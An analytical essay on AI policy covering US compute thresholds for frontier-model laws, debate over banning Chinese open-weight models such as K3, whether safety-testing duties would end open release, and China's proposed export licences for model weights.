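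The bigger gap is in the threshold, which is 10²⁶ operations in both American laws. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by Epoch AI, reports that as of 20 October no published Chinese model had reached that level, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. That would put the largest above the European threshold but at only a fifth of the American one. K3 would therefore probably fall outside both American laws, even though it competes with the best American products.

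Both laws also depend on who trained a model, not on who uses it for research. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they decide on internal use, send the government confidential summaries of the risks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that downloaded K3 and set 30,000 copies to work on AI research would have none of these duties until it started training a frontier model of its own.

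### The proposed ban on Chinese models

The US Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese models in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Tom's Hardware writes that reports of the administration reviving the idea appeared after K3's success, four days before the industry letter in July. The letter never mentions China, but it warns against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

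Microsoft and the other signers argued mostly on commercial grounds, saying that open weights give a business a cheaper option for routine work, control over its own data and a way to avoid depending on one supplier. Fortune reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not condemn a ban outright but said that "having more models is a good thing".

Amodei opposed a ban for a different reason. In his July post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI. That danger doesn't depend on whether American businesses use Chinese models, or even on whether China publishes them. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. He wanted the government to restrict chips and large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open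 or closed.

They were both right to oppose a ban on American use as a safety measure. It would not have stopped attackers, as Amodei pointed out, and it would have taken GLM away from Hugging Face in the middle of its investigation. It would have slowed Moonshot's research only by reducing its income. Shepard and Eastland report that China also threatened to retaliate against any penalties on its AI companies.

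By October, the US government had still not banned Chinese open-weight models. It had also not put their developers on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

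### Whether testing duties would end open release

A serious objection to Amodei's alternative of equal testing is that it could end open release of the most capable models while closed ones stay on sale. Suppose a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus, and a filter blocks almost every request for that help. A closed developer might pass a safety test because the filter is part of its product, but an open developer would fail with the same model because anyone who downloads it can leave the filter out.

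thezvi accepts this consequence. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law can't let people publish any model they like, whatever it can do, and also deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right. If a test finds that a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, preventing its publication is what the test is for. The objection is stronger against tests that are expensive or vague, because these could stop safe models too.

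The usual reply is that thresholds protect small developers. Amodei would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits only of developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. thezvi mentions an early complaint that the regulator could move the thresholds, but the bill only lets it raise them, so any change would exempt more developers.

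But the bill is less clear about people who modify someone else's model. It adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later retraining. On one reading, a student who spent $100 adjusting a published model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have trained a frontier model, and would have to publish a risk report or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress probably doesn't intend this, and could prevent it with a rule like Europe's one-third test.

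The thresholds also exempt models that probably need testing. For example, Moonshot is a startup, but its K3 model is close to the frontier. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to make an equally dangerous model, but the regulator couldn't lower the threshold to cover it. A threshold based on what a model can do would work better. Somebody would have to run a quick, cheap test on many models to find the few that need a thorough one.

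The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests rewarding developers for publishing tested models. AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would answer the fear that testing would end open models. But a fixed schedule would pressure the evaluators, so the companies should be able to miss a date without losing the exemption.

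Amodei acknowledges that American tests wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing, but he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten it too. The Chinese government may soon have a way to enforce such an agreement. On 16 October, two ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights of leading models. According to ChinaTalk, the rule would cover models with at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten in any of several kinds of ranking. K3 meets the size criterion, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

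Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's proposed export licences would not apply to services that let foreigners use a model without downloading it. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, so ChinaTalk expects companies to have a reason to publish before the rules are final. It is also unclear when uploading weights publicly would count as an export.

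If it does count, Chinese officials could refuse publication in advance. Neither American law would let officials do this without finding a catastrophic risk. ChinaTalk sees the draft as an attempt to protect intellectual property and state security, so Chinese officials might approve a model that endangers everyone or block a harmless but commercially valuable one. But a government that already licenses publication could add a test for biological risk fairly easily.
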